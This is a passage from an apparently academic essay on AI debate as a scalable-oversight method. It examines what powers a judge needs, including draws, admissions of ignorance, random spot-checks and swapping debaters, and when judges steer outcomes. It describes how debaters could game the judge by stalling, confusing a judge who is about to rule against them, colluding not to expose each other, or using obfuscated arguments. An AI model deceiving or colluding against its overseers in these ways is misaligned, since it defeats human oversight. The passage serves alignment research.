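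Training could also fill a gap by accident, if Alice recommends the roof once and wins. But that depends on the kind of exploration that Buhl and colleagues had no way to guarantee.

### What else a judge could be allowed to do

The most obvious extra power to give the judge is to declare a question undecided. The suspicious judge in the used-car debate could have used it, having recognized that most of the evidence was missing. But the debaters' reward for an undecided debate has to be chosen carefully.

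Suppose a debater scores 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If each side scores 0 for an undecided debate, both would rather make the question look settled, whatever the truth is. If each scores more than ½, two evenly matched debaters both gain by stalling. A score of exactly ½ keeps the total constant, but a debater who is about to lose can still gain by confusing the judge. Kovařík and Carey warn that penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate encourages a pact not to expose each other. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, training with debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

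Irving and colleagues instead make ignorance one of the answers a debater can defend, so there is still a winner. Alice might say that nobody can confidently choose between Alaska and Bali because they are too dissimilar. To beat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in the judge's mind.

The same idea works for a board game in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice can say that the game will take too long to resolve, and then try to delay the end while Bob tries to win quickly. She was wrong if he wins within 100 moves; otherwise, her admission of ignorance stands.

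If the judge accepts admissions of ignorance too easily, debaters will claim ignorance about everything. Developers would notice this because the system would stop being useful, but they might miss the opposite failure, in which a debater should have admitted ignorance but its opponent couldn't win by pointing this out.

A judge could also choose what to check. Zhang and colleagues describe a person reviewing a single model's claim, for example, that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The reviewer picks the checks, accepts the claim only after enough of them pass, and rejects it if time runs out first. The model can't lead the reviewer away from a conflict if the reviewer chooses at random which requirements to check.

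A reviewer who gains this control over the evidence may also reject many true claims. Suppose a faulty schedule breaks 5% of several thousand requirements. The reviewer needs 59 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding a fault. If each check of a correct schedule has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a fault, because the model answers badly or the reviewer makes a mistake, a correct schedule passes all 59 only 55% of the time.

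A judge who sets the question can bring back an option that the debaters left out. If the judge knows about the roof, they can ask whether it is more urgent than the boiler, and the debaters have to discuss it. This doesn't help a judge who has never heard of the roof. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, people can also refuse a way of dividing a question if it is hard to verify, even though it may be correct. Refusing limits where Alice can take the argument, but it doesn't supply a better way to divide the question.

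Replacing the debaters is the most direct way to fix a shared blind spot. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment and training as ways for a boss to bring employees' interests closer to her own, and a developer who chooses which models debate has a similar power. New debaters may think of the roof when the old ones didn't. But the developer still needs a reason to suspect that an option is missing, and the debate may not provide one.

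Kovařík and Carey distinguish the designer of a debate from the person who asks the question and from the judge, though one person may fill all three roles. The designer sets the permitted answers, the form of the arguments, the stopping rule and the rewards. A researcher who changes all of these and the judge at once can't tell which change mattered.

### When each view holds

The judge steers the outcome if the debaters can predict the verdict and at least one of them can find the answer that the judge's standard favours, gains by offering it, and can defend it before time runs out. The judge must also be right about the point on which the debate ends. Counting primes with perfect debaters meets all of these conditions. The condition that the debater can defend the answer can fail when an argument is obfuscated, because an honest debater may know the right answer and still be unable to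 defend it.

The best experimental evidence for steering comes from the training runs by Kenton and colleagues, in which the verdicts overcame an instruction to Alice to give wrong answers. But that test changed only the goal Alice was given, not how much mathematics she knew.

Nobody in the eight cases ran the opposite test, training the same debaters for judges with different aims. Kenton and colleagues varied how able the judge was, but their judges always decided whether the final answer was correct. A developer could train one copy of Alice for a judge who wants the shortest correct proof and another for a judge who wants the easiest one to follow. If the two copies wrote different proofs, each better by its own judge's standard, that would show steering much more directly.

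The judge is better described as ratifying the outcome when it can't assess the answers and follows whoever seems best informed, or when both debaters have already settled on an answal that no change in the judge's standard would alter. Because both debaters had missed the roof, the school's boiler was their answer under either of the first two standards.

Many of the experiments fall between steering the outcome and ratifying it. A judge choosing between two answers from a reading test can reverse the result by applying a different standard to the quotations. But if both answers are wrong, even the best judge will pick a wrong one.
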